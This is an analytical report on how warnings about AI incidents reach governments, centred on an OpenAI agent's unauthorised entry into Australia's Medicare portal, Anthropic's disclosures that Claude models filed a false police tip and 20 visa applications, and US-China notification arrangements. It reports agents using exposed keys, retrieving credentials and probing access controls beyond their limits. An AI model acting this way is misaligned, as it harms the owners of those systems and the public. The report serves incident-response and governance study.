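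Australia's AI Safety Institute did too. One of Gallagher's staff had texted McDonald to ask whether the agency had involved the institute. McDonald replied that it hadn't, because its work so far had been to verify the flaw, limit the damage and look for further intrusion. The staffer suggested advising the institute on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The institute's general manager contacted McDonald soon afterwards.

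The delays had different causes:

| Interval | Length | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal; OpenAI records it | Up to 54 days | Sender: OpenAI had not searched its test runs, and the agency's own defences missed the intrusion |
| OpenAI records it; OpenAI sends the email | At least 29 days | Sender: OpenAI wanted to establish the facts first |
| Email arrives; someone reads it | 35½ hours | Address: a public inbox with a daily check |
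| Someone reads it; the agency confirms the flaw | Four days, including a weekend | Classification: staff treated it as an unverified tip |
| The agency confirms the flaw; the portal goes offline | Within a day | No serious delay |
| Portal goes offline; Gallagher's advisers hear | Two days | Order of notification, and probably the "low" label |
| Gallagher's advisers hear; the Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear | Two days | Order of notification: the minister's own briefings came first |
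| Prime Minister's office hears; the public hears | Five days | Probably concern about publicity, and time to check the facts |

The address and the classification slowed the repair. The order of notification meant politicians found out later, but the portal was already offline by then, so telling Albanese on 15 September would not have closed the flaw any sooner. OpenAI caused the largest delays. If it had been required to send a first notice within 72 hours of recording the breach, its email would have arrived by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. Removing every delay inside the Australian government would have taken the portal offline less than six days earlier.

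Fear of being caught unprepared by publicity may have sped up the warning inside the government, although Gallagher had already asked for her urgent meeting on Thursday. On Friday 18 September, one of her staff emailed McDonald about OpenAI's new framework for publishing cases of misbehaviour, and asked whether the company would publish this one too. McDonald said he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent. The Prime Minister's office heard the next day.

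### What the "low" label left out

The label "low" has held up fairly well as a judgement of the damage. Albanese and Marles both later described the direct effects as minor. But the label also seems to have influenced who was told and when, and there were reasons to tell the government besides damage. The incident was the first of its kind in Australia, and the same actor might have accessed other agencies' systems.

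OpenAI's review in mid-August also identified activity at the Institute of Health and Welfare, the Victorian Department of Health and the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales. Services Australia could see only its own logs, so it couldn't judge how far the problem extended. A national body that had notices from all four agencies could have combined them.

The label also depended partly on OpenAI's account. The company wrote in its email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, and the 18 September briefing for Gallagher repeated this. But in a later public statement, reproduced by IT-Online, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Services Australia was already comparing its own logs with the notice, which was the right precaution. A label based on the sender's first account should stay provisional until that comparison is finished.

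Ministers had the same problem when they spoke publicly. Marles said that the agents' dealings with the other three websites appeared to be "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. A few days later, OpenAI said agents had used an exposed access key to query the Victorian system, and had tried and failed to get past access controls at the Institute of Health and Welfare. "Entirely normal" was too reassuring, even though nobody's medical records were involved. Two more weeks' notice would have given officials time to ask OpenAI what had happened at each site.

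### The taskforce, the apology and Singapore's demand

Albanese announced the breach from New York on 24 September, Australian time, along with a taskforce to review how the government handles AI-related cyber incidents. His department led the taskforce, which included the AI Safety Institute, the national cyber coordinator and the Office of AI, created in July to oversee national AI standards. Albanese said investigators would also ask why government systems had failed to detect the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

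On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by federal agencies. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. HeadTopics adds that companies that report on time should get some protection from penalties, and that the planned national standards would set out a proper notification process. The government has not said how many hours or days "rapidly" allows. It has also kept the full review secret, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the review examined the agency's own inbox.

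The review may need to address another gap in how reports are passed between agencies. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Services Australia had told the signals directorate, but that evidently didn't count as a report to the police.

OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and promised to work with the government on how labs and governments should identify, disclose and respond to such behaviour. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, had said that notices should be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's had not met those requirements. At the parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, Kwon accepted most of this. He said the company had learned to inform people even when it had only partial information, and to use "all the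 right channels" so that several parts of a government would know. OpenAI had also begun reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

A week later, on 13 October, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, K. Shanmugam, said that Singapore and other countries had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately, so that governments could follow events in real time. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, replied on 15 October that the company would alert affected organisations immediately once it was "confident" that it had identified an incident. He gave no deadline and said OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*.

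Lehane's promise is weaker than Kwon's. OpenAI spent 29 days becoming confident before it emailed Australia, and it could do so again without breaking its promise to Singapore. Lehane's explanation was that some governments prefer a deep analysis, while others want to know as soon as the company does. A short first notice followed by the analysis would satisfy both groups.

OpenAI is also working with Australia on a formal reporting protocol. Lehane favoured common international standards for reporting, with each government free to set its own deadline.

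### Who inside a government should be the contact

Kwon's "right channels" are not obvious in advance. The cases Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 are a useful test of this, because one involved a city police force and another a federal ministry.

Only the Philadelphia police could have undone any damage from the false tip. It mentioned a street listed on the police page, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. If the spam filter hadn't caught it, detectives might have spent days on the lead or questioned an innocent person, and they would have needed to hear from Anthropic directly. An official in Washington had no access to the tip and no part in the investigation, so routing the notice through the White House first would only have added a step.

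The visa applications are different because the affected agency was part of the federal government. The State Department could find the 20 forms and make sure nobody processed them, but it could not see that Claude models had also misused other organisations' systems. Anthropic's cases involved federal, state and local government websites, including a local government's property map and a state agency's public dashboard. A central office that received all the notices could warn agencies that nobody had contacted yet.

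Anthropic notified affected agencies as well as the White House. It told the Philadelphia police on Wednesday 7 October and contacted State Department officials on Thursday, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026). On Friday it told the White House's Super Intelligence Force and published its report. Anthropic said it had notified every agency involved, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The White House therefore heard within about two days of the first known notice to an affected agency, compared with nine days for the central government in Australia.

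That order was sensible, but the notices were late. Accounts disagree about the dates of the visa applications, and so about how late the notices were. Hoefer dates the applications to between May and August 2026, whereas PJ Media cites a State Department official who said 19 were from August 2025 and one was from May 2026. If the official is right, the department heard about most of them about 14 months afterwards. Anthropic began the transcript review that found most of its cases only in July 2026, so even a perfect contact list would have shortened the delay by at most the days after it found them.

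A lab should therefore start by warning the owner of the affected system and a national contact point at the same time. The owner's staff can undo the damage and should not have to wait for a forwarded message. The contact point needs the warning too, because otherwise the rest of the response depends on the owner's habits, as it did in Australia. A lab will also sometimes be unable to find the right person to warn. A small town or a state museum is unlikely ever to have an AI incident desk, so the contact point has to be able to reach it. Two of the four Australian bodies belonged to states, and a contact list limited to federal agencies would have missed them.

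### What the receiving side needs

Australia had a signals directorate, a cyber security office, an AI Safety Institute and, since July, an Office of AI, but it had no agreed way to get one email to all of them.

A staffed contact point would have sped up the repair more than any other change. Services Australia took the portal offline on the second working day after it began testing the flaw. If it had started testing on the Thursday morning when the email arrived, it could probably have taken the portal offline by Friday evening, four days earlier. This wouldn't necessarily require new staff, because the agency could forward notices from AI labs straight to the operations centre that already works through the night.

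Officials also have to know that a notice is genuine, particularly if their inbox attracts hoaxes. Labs could register their duty officers' names and phone numbers in advance, so that an official who receives an alarming email can call a number already on file. A digital signature would confirm the sender faster. The signals directorate reached OpenAI's Australian staff on 16 September, and a similar call on 10 September could have settled whether the email was real. Authentication proves only who sent a message, and OpenAI's account of the credentials shows that a genuine sender can be wrong. The public inbox has to stay open for researchers and victims who aren't on any register.

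A routing list names the people who receive a warning at the same time. In Australia, each office passed the warning to the next, so the delays added up. With a list, the signals directorate and the AI Safety Institute would have heard on the first day, and the institute could have helped question OpenAI about how the model behaved. Ministers should receive a narrower set of warnings, because they will soon stop reading if an agency sends them every suspected software flaw.

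The narrower list needs a rule for incidents of unclear severity. A workable rule is that officials tell ministers the same day if an AI agent has entered a government system without permission, however small the damage looks. Officials can apply this before they know what the agent took. Under this rule, Gallagher would have learned of the breach by 15 September, when her agency confirmed the flaw. As such incidents become common, the rule will need a higher threshold.

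Nobody seems to have counted how many governments have arrangements for handling warnings about AI incidents. The closest evidence is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which assessed 24 countries from public information as of 31 August. Sixteen had fairly stable arrangements for spotting and monitoring signs of risk, but only six had them for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses. Seven had them for notifying other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises, and about 40% had them for responding to and learning from incidents.

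These figures are only a rough guide. The study does not count duty officers, registered senders or routing lists separately, and a government may have good reason to keep its emergency phone numbers out of public documents. A stable arrangement on paper also doesn't guarantee that someone will answer in the middle of the night. Even when a government names a recipient, outsiders may not be able to see delays. According to Fortune (2026), the European Commission would not say when it had received OpenAI's report on the German wiki.

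There is even less evidence on exercises. In December 2025, 36 experts from 12 countries discussed preparations for serious AI incidents in a closed session, which The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises. They said that many organisations had never tested their response plans or tried their communication channels under realistic conditions. They also warned that confusion about who is in charge wastes time in a crisis. These are practitioners' impressions, not survey results, but the Medicare documents fit them well.

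The Future Society recommends that regulators hold tabletop exercises, in which officials and companies talk through an invented incident. These are good for settling who has authority, but they usually begin with all the participants already gathered. A government could test the earlier steps by having a lab send an unannounced practice notice to an agency's public inbox on a Friday night, then recording when the system's owner, the signals agency, the AI institute and the minister's office each learned of it.

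## Warning foreign governments

Australia is an American ally, and nobody in its government seems to have suspected that the US government had ordered OpenAI's agent to enter the Medicare portal. If the agent had instead broken into a health ministry server in Beijing, Chinese officials would have had to consider that possibility first. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Neither country has publicly explained what would count as an incident or who would answer a message.

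### Why a state might tell a rival, and why it might not

One reason to report an accident is to avoid being mistaken for an attacker. Suppose Chinese engineers find an AI agent inside the control system of a power grid and trace it to an American lab. Before hearing anything from Washington, they put the chance of a deliberate attack at 30%. They expect the American government to send a notice after 90% of accidents. They also expect one after 40% of deliberate attacks, because "it was an accident" is an obvious excuse. If a notice arrives, the chance that this was an attack becomes

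(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.16

If no notice arrives, the same calculation gives 0.72. These numbers are invented, but the direction of the result holds whenever notices are more common after accidents than after attacks. Silence raises the estimate so much only because the engineers expected a notice. Without a channel, they would learn very little from silence, and their estimate would stay near 30%. Two governments that set up a channel and then fail to use it may therefore end up more suspicious of each other than if they had never agreed to one.

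It would also help to require each notice to include logs that are hard to fake. If a notice therefore followed only 10% of attacks, a government that received one could lower its estimate of the chance that the incident was an attack to under 5%.

The other reason to warn a foreign government is to get its help. If an agent has copied itself onto rented servers in Shenzhen, American police and the lab that built it can't switch those servers off, so they need Chinese companies or officials to do it.

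There are also good reasons to keep quiet. A notice can reveal a weakness, such as a flaw that lets agents out of a widely used test environment. It can also reveal a capability, since telling a rival that a model got into its grid shows that the model can do so. If an intelligence agency discovered the incident, the notice may show the rival what that agency can detect.

Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary published on a Chinese business site, relays a CNN report about a near miss in spring 2026. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the assessment and had the operation stopped. If troops had boarded the ship, Washington would have badly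 needed a quick way to explain the mistake to Beijing, but the explanation would have revealed which ships American analysts were watching and how they used AI to do it. The Pentagon declined to comment to CNN, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

Much of this conflict disappears if the first notice contains only what the victim needs to find the intruder, and leaves out how the lab trained the model and who first spotted the problem. But any notice, however narrow, reveals that the agent succeeded.

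### The agreement of September 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in 2023, and Xi Jinping appeared serious about an emergency channel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). When delegations met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that China naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. In November 2024, however, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

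Official dialogue then lapsed for more than two years, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). According to the Los Angeles Times, the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, which both governments saw as a powerful hacking tool, revived interest in a channel before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Huxiu suggests that the cargo ship prompted the September agreement, because CNN published its story on 18 September and trade negotiators began meeting in New York two days later. Neither government has linked the ship to the agreement, and officials had been discussing a channel since at least May, so the story can at most have added urgency.

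The governments describe what they agreed in very similar terms:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | China-US AI dialogue on risks and benefits |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warnings | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI incidents |

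The American wording comes from a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording from the seventh of eight points in CCTV News' *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026). The different names are mostly a matter of taste. China's foreign ministry said it "respects" the American term, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

The word "incident" could cause more trouble. American guidance on control incidents concerns agents acting without instructions, while Chinese rules on cybersecurity incidents grade them largely by the damage done. If an agent escaped but did no damage, that might count as an incident under the American guidance but not under the Chinese rules. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, describes the channel as being for "major" emergencies, but the official Chinese text does not use that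 word.

Trade negotiators lead the dialogue. The Global Times reported that China's commerce ministry named Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the dialogue's leads and said they had held a first session in September. This ties the dialogue to trade talks that both governments want to continue, but it also means a tariff dispute could interrupt it. Someone still has to connect the two economic officials with people who can read an agent's logs.

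On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and described a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that each government would swiftly notify the other of a serious incident involving "its" models. As of 17 November, the public documents still did not specify what makes an incident reportable, who would staff the channel, what either side should do after an alert, or a deadline more precise than "swiftly".

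The phrase "its models" is also unclear. Huxiu reports that by September Chinese models were handling about three times as much traffic as American ones on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many different models. Chinese labs publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone can run them. If a company in Brazil runs a Chinese model that breaks into an American bank, the developer in China has no logs and may never hear about it. Brazil's government would be best placed to send a warning, but it is not part of the agreement.

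### What happened in November

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks, according to the Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that both favoured at least minimal limits on AI. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, as 張 (2026) reported in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. The next day he announced "joint guardrails" without saying what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

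Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the summit contains this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A spoken understanding has some value between two leaders who meet several times a year, but it gives a duty officer very little guidance.

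The separate AI dialogue was also due that month, and UDN reported that both governments had confirmed 27 November as the date. When the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres on 16 November, Beijing objected but did not call off the talks. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described them as upcoming. It is unclear whether they went ahead.

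### Proposals for the trigger, and the labs' part in it

Experts interviewed by VOA suggested three triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said both leaders should quickly be told of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or something similarly critical.

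These proposals can be combined because they suit different recipients. Technical staff could exchange notices about incidents that meet Triolo's trigger, ministers could hear about those that meet Chan's, and leaders could deal with those that meet Sisson's. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, the July 2026 breach would have met only Triolo's trigger, so a channel with only the highest threshold would have carried no warning at any point.

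Triolo's trigger would need some filtering. In one incident, an Anthropic model scanned about 9,000 targets, and a separate notice for each Chinese address among them would have been useless. One notice per incident, listing the addresses, would be manageable.

In *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, Li Yan, who heads the technology and cybersecurity institute at a leading Chinese state think tank, also supports a mechanism for reporting safety incidents and agreed red lines for high-risk behaviour. Agreeing on who applies the threshold for reporting is harder. According to Huxiu, the main unresolved disagreement is over who decides what counts as a "serious national security threat", and China does not want one side to control the definition. The simplest solution is to let either government send a notice whenever it thinks one is warranted, and to require notices for a short written list of events.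 The recipient would then hear about an event without first having to agree that it was serious.

A government can only warn others about an incident it knows about. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States still has no such federal rule. If the Medicare server had been in Shanghai, then even with an excellent hotline, the American government would have had nothing to send during the 29 days that OpenAI spent checking its facts. By the arithmetic above, Chinese officials who found the agent themselves would have taken American silence as a sign of guilt, even though Washington didn't know about the incident.

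An American lab could write to the Chinese victim directly, as OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. The lab's lawyers would probably hesitate, since the letter would give technical details of an American model's hacking ability to an organisation in a country subject to export controls. Federal guidance could list in advance what a lab may send without asking permission.

### China's four-phase emergency system

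China would fit AI incidents into a general system for emergencies that it already uses for floods, industrial accidents and epidemics. The Emergency Response Law, passed in 2007 and revised in 2024, divides the work into four phases:

| Phase | General task | What it could mean for an AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Write plans, hold drills, assign duties | Decide who can order a model offline, and practise doing it |
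| Monitoring and early warning | Collect signs of danger, assess them, issue graded warnings | Watch for agents leaving their limits, and alert other operators |
| Response and rescue | Grade the emergency and take measures to contain it | Suspend the service, cancel credentials, preserve logs |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Restore services, investigate, revise the plans | Repair the model, find the cause, check it before restarting |

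The government grades most emergencies on four levels, from ordinary to particularly serious, and the level determines how high up the hierarchy responsibility goes. If the first official to see an incident grades it correctly, the government doesn't have to improvise who is responsible, as Australia did.

China's emergency planning began to cover AI in February 2025, when the government issued a national emergency plan that mentions AI security among the risks to prepare for. In April, Xi told the Politburo that China should build systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. In September, the national cybersecurity standards committee published an emergency response guide for companies that run generative AI services. The guide is advisory, but compulsory rules for reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect in November 2025. They give most network operators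 four hours to report an incident at the second-lowest severity level or above, and operators of critical infrastructure one hour.

Those deadlines are far shorter than California's 15 days or New York's 72 hours. However, the rules mainly address operators whose own networks have been damaged. If a Chinese lab's agent broke into someone else's network without causing the lab any loss, the lab could argue that the victim had the duty to report. If the victim was abroad, nobody in China would then have to report. The four phases also cover only what Chinese bodies do at home. They get information to top officials efficiently, but whether to tell a foreign government remains a political decision for those officials.

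### The convention written after Chernobyl

States have previously accepted a duty to report dangerous accidents to each other. Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told no other country. On the morning of 28 April, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden set off radiation alarms on their way in. Swedish officials ruled out a leak at their own plant and questioned the Soviet government, which announced the accident that evening, almost three days after the explosion.

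Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The Soviet Union signed it on the first day, and the United States and China are parties. The convention covers accidents at civil and many military facilities if they have released, or are likely to release, radioactive material across a border and this could affect another country's safety. The state where the accident happened must "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which passes the notice on. The convention does not require countries to report nuclear weapons accidents, but the nuclear powers said they would do so voluntarily.

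The convention answers each of the questions that the US-China agreement leaves open. The third column covers a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on nuclear accidents:

| | US-China AI channel, 2026 | Nuclear notification convention, 1986 | US-Soviet accidents agreement, 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Undefined; Bessent mentioned "serious" incidents | A release that may cross a border and affect safety there | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk war |
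| Deadline | "Swiftly", according to Bessent | "Forthwith" | Immediately |
| Staff | Undefined | National contact points available at all hours | The staff of the Moscow-Washington hotline |
| Duty afterwards | Undefined | Send updates and, where practicable, answer questions | The weapon's owner must try to make it harmless |

Both older agreements name a recipient and require notice even when an event's consequences are still only likely or possible, though neither sets a deadline in hours. The named recipient and the early notice would be the easiest features to copy. An AI agreement could require notice when an agent has entered, or is likely to enter, a system in the other country without permission.

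The convention's record is mixed. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Olivier Masson and colleagues concluded in 2019 that it had probably come from the Mayak nuclear complex in Russia. The Russian nuclear company Rosatom denied any accident, and no government sent a notice. The levels in Europe were too low to endanger anyone, so Russia could also have argued that the convention didn't require one. AI companies already make the same argument when they read "serious incident" narrowly.

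Radiation is also easier to detect and trace than AI incidents. Sweden, and later Germany and France, could detect it with instruments and work out roughly where it came from, so a government that hid a large release was likely to be caught. By contrast, Services Australia did not notice an agent in its own server for nearly three months. An AI convention would therefore put less pressure on governments to be honest unless they also got much better at tracing agents to their operators.

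### The Moscow-Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a letter from Khrushchev to Kennedy took about 12 hours to be delivered and translated. The two governments opened a direct link the following year. It carried text rather than voice, which gave translators time to work and reduced the risk of misunderstanding. Operators at each end exchanged test messages around the clock to make sure the link would work when needed.

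The first serious use of the hotline between Washington and Moscow, during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, included the kind of message that AI accidents may require. Israeli forces had attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, where the aircraft were going and why, so that Soviet forces nearby would not think the United States was joining the war.

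Johnson knew what his own aircraft were doing, but a president reporting a runaway AI agent would be repeating a company's account and might not know what the agent would do next. EconoTimes describes an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in which Christopher LaRoche also uses the Cold War links as a model. He argues that Washington and Beijing still lack shared criteria for sending a notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so either could misread a technical failure as an attack.

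In 2013 the United States and Russia extended their crisis links to cover cyber incidents, which makes the links a closer precedent for AI incidents. President Obama used one of them in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. The message arrived, but a working channel could do little to stop deliberate interference.

### Calls that nobody answered

China and the United States have had hotlines for years, with worse results. On 1 April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. American diplomats phoned Chinese officials for hours without getting an answer. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart. China's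 defence ministry refused, and later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

The failures had different causes. In 2001, the Chinese officials who received the calls probably had no authority to say anything until their leaders had settled on a position. In 2023, Beijing had a position and expressed it by refusing to talk. A rule letting the duty officer acknowledge a message and promise a reply, without commenting on its content, could fix the first problem. The second is harder to fix because refusing contact is an easy and visible way to show anger, and an AI incident that damaged something in China would give Beijing a reason to be angry.

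Regular talks have also been interrupted. China suspended meetings with the US military on safety at sea in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The meetings did not resume until April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The two sides have met twice a year since then. CCTV News reports that their armed forces agreed in September 2026 to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

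Triolo thinks an AI incident channel could remain useful in periods of tension if it protects sensitive information. Judging by the naval talks, this is optimistic if the channel depends on meetings. A better precedent is the 1988 agreement under which Moscow and Washington notify each other of long-range missile launches. In 2023, Russia said it would keep sending these notices even after it had suspended its main nuclear arms treaty with the United States. The notices are routine, technical and useful to both sides, and neither side has to appear friendly to send them. An AI channel that carried notices about minor incidents every few weeks would have a better chance of surviving the next dispute than one reserved for disasters. This is another reason for Triolo's low trigger.

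There is little political support for anything more ambitious. Trump said after the September summit that he was "not looking to open it up" because America was ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the summit's limited results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

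### Grok and the regulators

A warning channel matters less when everyone can see the incident. In late December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that its chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs of real women and children to undress them. The images were public, so no government needed a lab or a foreign ministry to tell it. Each then dealt with the same company separately:

| Date (2026) | Action |
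|---|---|
| 2 January | India gives X 72 hours to report on what it has done; French ministers refer the images to prosecutors |
| 5 January | Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, demands an explanation |
| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents about Grok |
| 9 January | X limits image generation in Grok's replies to paying users |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia, then Malaysia, blocks Grok |
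| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | California opens an investigation; X announces that Grok will no longer edit photographs of real people into revealing clothes |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens formal proceedings |

Acting separately let India and Indonesia move without waiting for slower governments. The growing number of investigations and blocks probably also helped push X from its weak first measure to a stronger one within a week. A joint body that needed every government's agreement might not have sent even a letter by 14 January.

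But the regulators were asking the same company much the same questions, and each had to check the answers itself. Journalists found ways around the new limits after X announced them. With a common channel, one regulator could have tested each change and shared the results with the rest, and they could have agreed on a single list of data for X to preserve. They could also have jointly requested a worldwide fix. X initially described part of its new restriction as applying only where such images were illegal, so protection depended on where the user was. None of this would have required the regulators to give up their own powers or choose the same penalty.

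Gomez and colleagues concluded that the case should have triggered an international response. None was available because no government had a list of whom to call in other governments about a problem with a chatbot.

### Declarations and what they commit anyone to

Several wider efforts could provide such a list, but as of December 2026 none imposed a binding duty to warn another country about an AI incident.

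| Effort | Who takes part | What it commits them to | Warnings about incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes, 2024 | Ten founding members, including the US, the EU, Britain and Japan, but not China | Cooperation on research and joint testing of models | No duty |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" | A promise to share alerts about serious incidents, without a deadline |
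| Manchester Compact, proposed 30 November 2026 | Britain hopes for the G20 | Nothing yet | Would cover disclosure of risks and incidents |
| UN Secretary-General's appeal, 23 November 2026 | Addressed to all countries | Nothing; it asks for a global framework within a year | Not specified |

The safety institutes have the most relevant skills. Their staff have run the same tests on the same models in several countries, so they could check whether a fault reported in one country also exists in another. In December 2025 they renamed their network to emphasise measurement and evaluation. It remains a group of scientists with no power to give orders. Australia's institute was a member but did not hear about the Medicare breach until nine days after OpenAI's email.

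The Paris Call comes closest to a promise to warn. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, France and Canada signed it, while the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, according to The Next Web. OpenAI has promised to share alerts about serious incidents but the US government has not, so the French government could hear about an American incident before the US government does. That would be fine for repairing a French server, but awkward if the incident also affected China, because the American officials responsible for the US-China channel would learn of it from the French.

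China and the United States disagree about whether a global framework is desirable. After the September summit, China's foreign ministry said that the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI, alongside talks with Washington, according to UDN's *中美AI對話 陸外交部：應堅持發揮聯合國主渠道作用*. VOA reported that Trump, speaking in Shenzhen, opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Al Jazeera reported that António Guterres has called for independent oversight within a year, but the current American administration seems unlikely to accept that.

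Britain's proposal has somewhat better prospects, because the G20 includes both rivals and Britain will chair it in 2027. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the compact to cover human oversight, independent checks and beneficial use as well as incidents. Negotiators could separate out the least controversial part, a directory in which each government names an office that answers calls about AI incidents at any hour. The 1986 convention requires the same for nuclear accidents. A government could join the directory without agreeing to regulate anything.

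## Delivered warnings that brought no timely action: epidemics and famine

Officials can receive a warning promptly, believe it and still do nothing. Few public inquiries have examined AI warnings yet, but epidemics and famines have a longer record, and investigators have searched emails, minutes and forecasts to find out who knew what and when.

### Ebola in West Africa, 2014

The most serious warning in world health is a "public health emergency of international concern", which WHO's director-general can declare under the International Health Regulations. The director-general first consults a committee of experts, and the affected country may present its case to them. WHO can then issue temporary recommendations, which no country has to follow. A declaration mainly serves to get governments' attention and money.

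Guinea announced an Ebola outbreak on 22 March 2014, and WHO declared an emergency on 8 August. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity that had been fighting Ebola for 20 years, recounts its public warnings in *Pushed to the Limit and Beyond* (2015). *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show*, an Associated Press investigation published by CBS News, describes private warnings from WHO's own staff.

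| Date (2014) | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | MSF calls the outbreak unprecedented because cases are so widely spread | WHO's spokesman disputes this the next day |
| Mid-April | A WHO Ebola expert in Africa asks Geneva for half a dozen experienced responders | WHO sends a leading expert, along with managers who, according to MSF's local chief, often knew nothing about Ebola |
| 4 June | WHO staff in Africa propose declaring an emergency | A director in Geneva advises against it |
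| 21 June | MSF says the epidemic is out of control and it cannot cope alone | Officials in Guinea and Sierra Leone accuse it of spreading panic |
| Late June | MSF asks WHO's outbreak network to send help to Liberia | None comes, by MSF's account |
| 30 July | MSF's president urges WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, to declare an emergency | Chan does so nine days later |

By then about 1,000 people had died, and 130 days had passed since MSF's first public warning.

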